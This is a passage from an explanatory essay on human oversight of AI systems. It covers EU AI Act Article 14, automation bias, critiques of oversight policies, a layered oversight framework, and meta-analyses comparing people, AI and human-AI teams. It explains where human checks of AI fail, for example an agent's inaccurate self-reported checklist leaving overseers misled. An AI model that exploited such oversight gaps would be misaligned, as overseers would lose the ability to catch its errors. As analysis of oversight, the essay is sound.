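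One reason may be that the checklist depended on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a green tick beside that requirement. People also sometimes accepted a wrong result because the agent's overall plan seemed reasonable, although an agent with a reasonable plan can still read the wrong line of a price list.

### What the law requires

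Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Developers must supply each system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported that month.

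The research on warnings suggests that the awareness requirement will achieve little on its own. A developer might try to meet it with a general warning in the manual. A list of conditions in which the system fails, or practice cases drawn from its real errors, would be more likely to help overseers decide what to check.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence did not support. He argues that such policies give a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. He proposes relying mainly on institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people could oversee it.

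The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the rule. If a hospital would use a network anyway, a radiologist who catches one in five of its errors is better than nobody, provided she introduces fewer errors than she catches. But if the hospital buys a bad network only because a radiologist will check it, the rule has made patients less safe.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism, including that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. But they conclude that oversight should be designed as a system with several layers. One person corrects individual outputs, others monitor the AI's performance over a longer period and retrain it if necessary, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Gaube and colleagues would judge the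 whole system by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The extra layers could catch errors that no single reviewer can see. A radiologist looking at one film can't tell that the network is responding to the hospital's scanner, but someone comparing a month of results would notice if it flagged most of the healthy patients. The design is plausible, but the paper only proposes a framework and doesn't test whether it works. The design is also closer to Green's position than it first seems, since both would place much of the burden on the organisation.

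### People and AI compared with either alone

Even a good checker may do worse than the machine she is checking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each comparison as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

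*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

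People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. In the update, the comparison with the better of the two comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

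The averages conceal an important difference. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both people and AI when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, combinations did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment included both situations:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

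Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones has little basis for overruling it. As AI systems improve, there may be more tasks in which people have little basis for overruling them.

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but in the update, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. This gain may not come from better checking. Other evidence suggests that explanations may make people follow an AI more often, whether or not it is right. If the AI is better than they are, their scores will then rise even if they still can't recognise its errors. The analyses also compare different experiments, which may differ in more than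 their explanations.

In the update, combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that too is only a correlation. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that tried this. Dividing the work well requires knowing who is better at which part. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably indicate which ones. The best method of choosing between the person's answer and the model's raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. A hospital would do better if it had already tested its network separately on films from portable scanners and found that the radiologist read those more accurately. It could then send those films straight to her, so she would not have to guess which of the network's answers to doubt.
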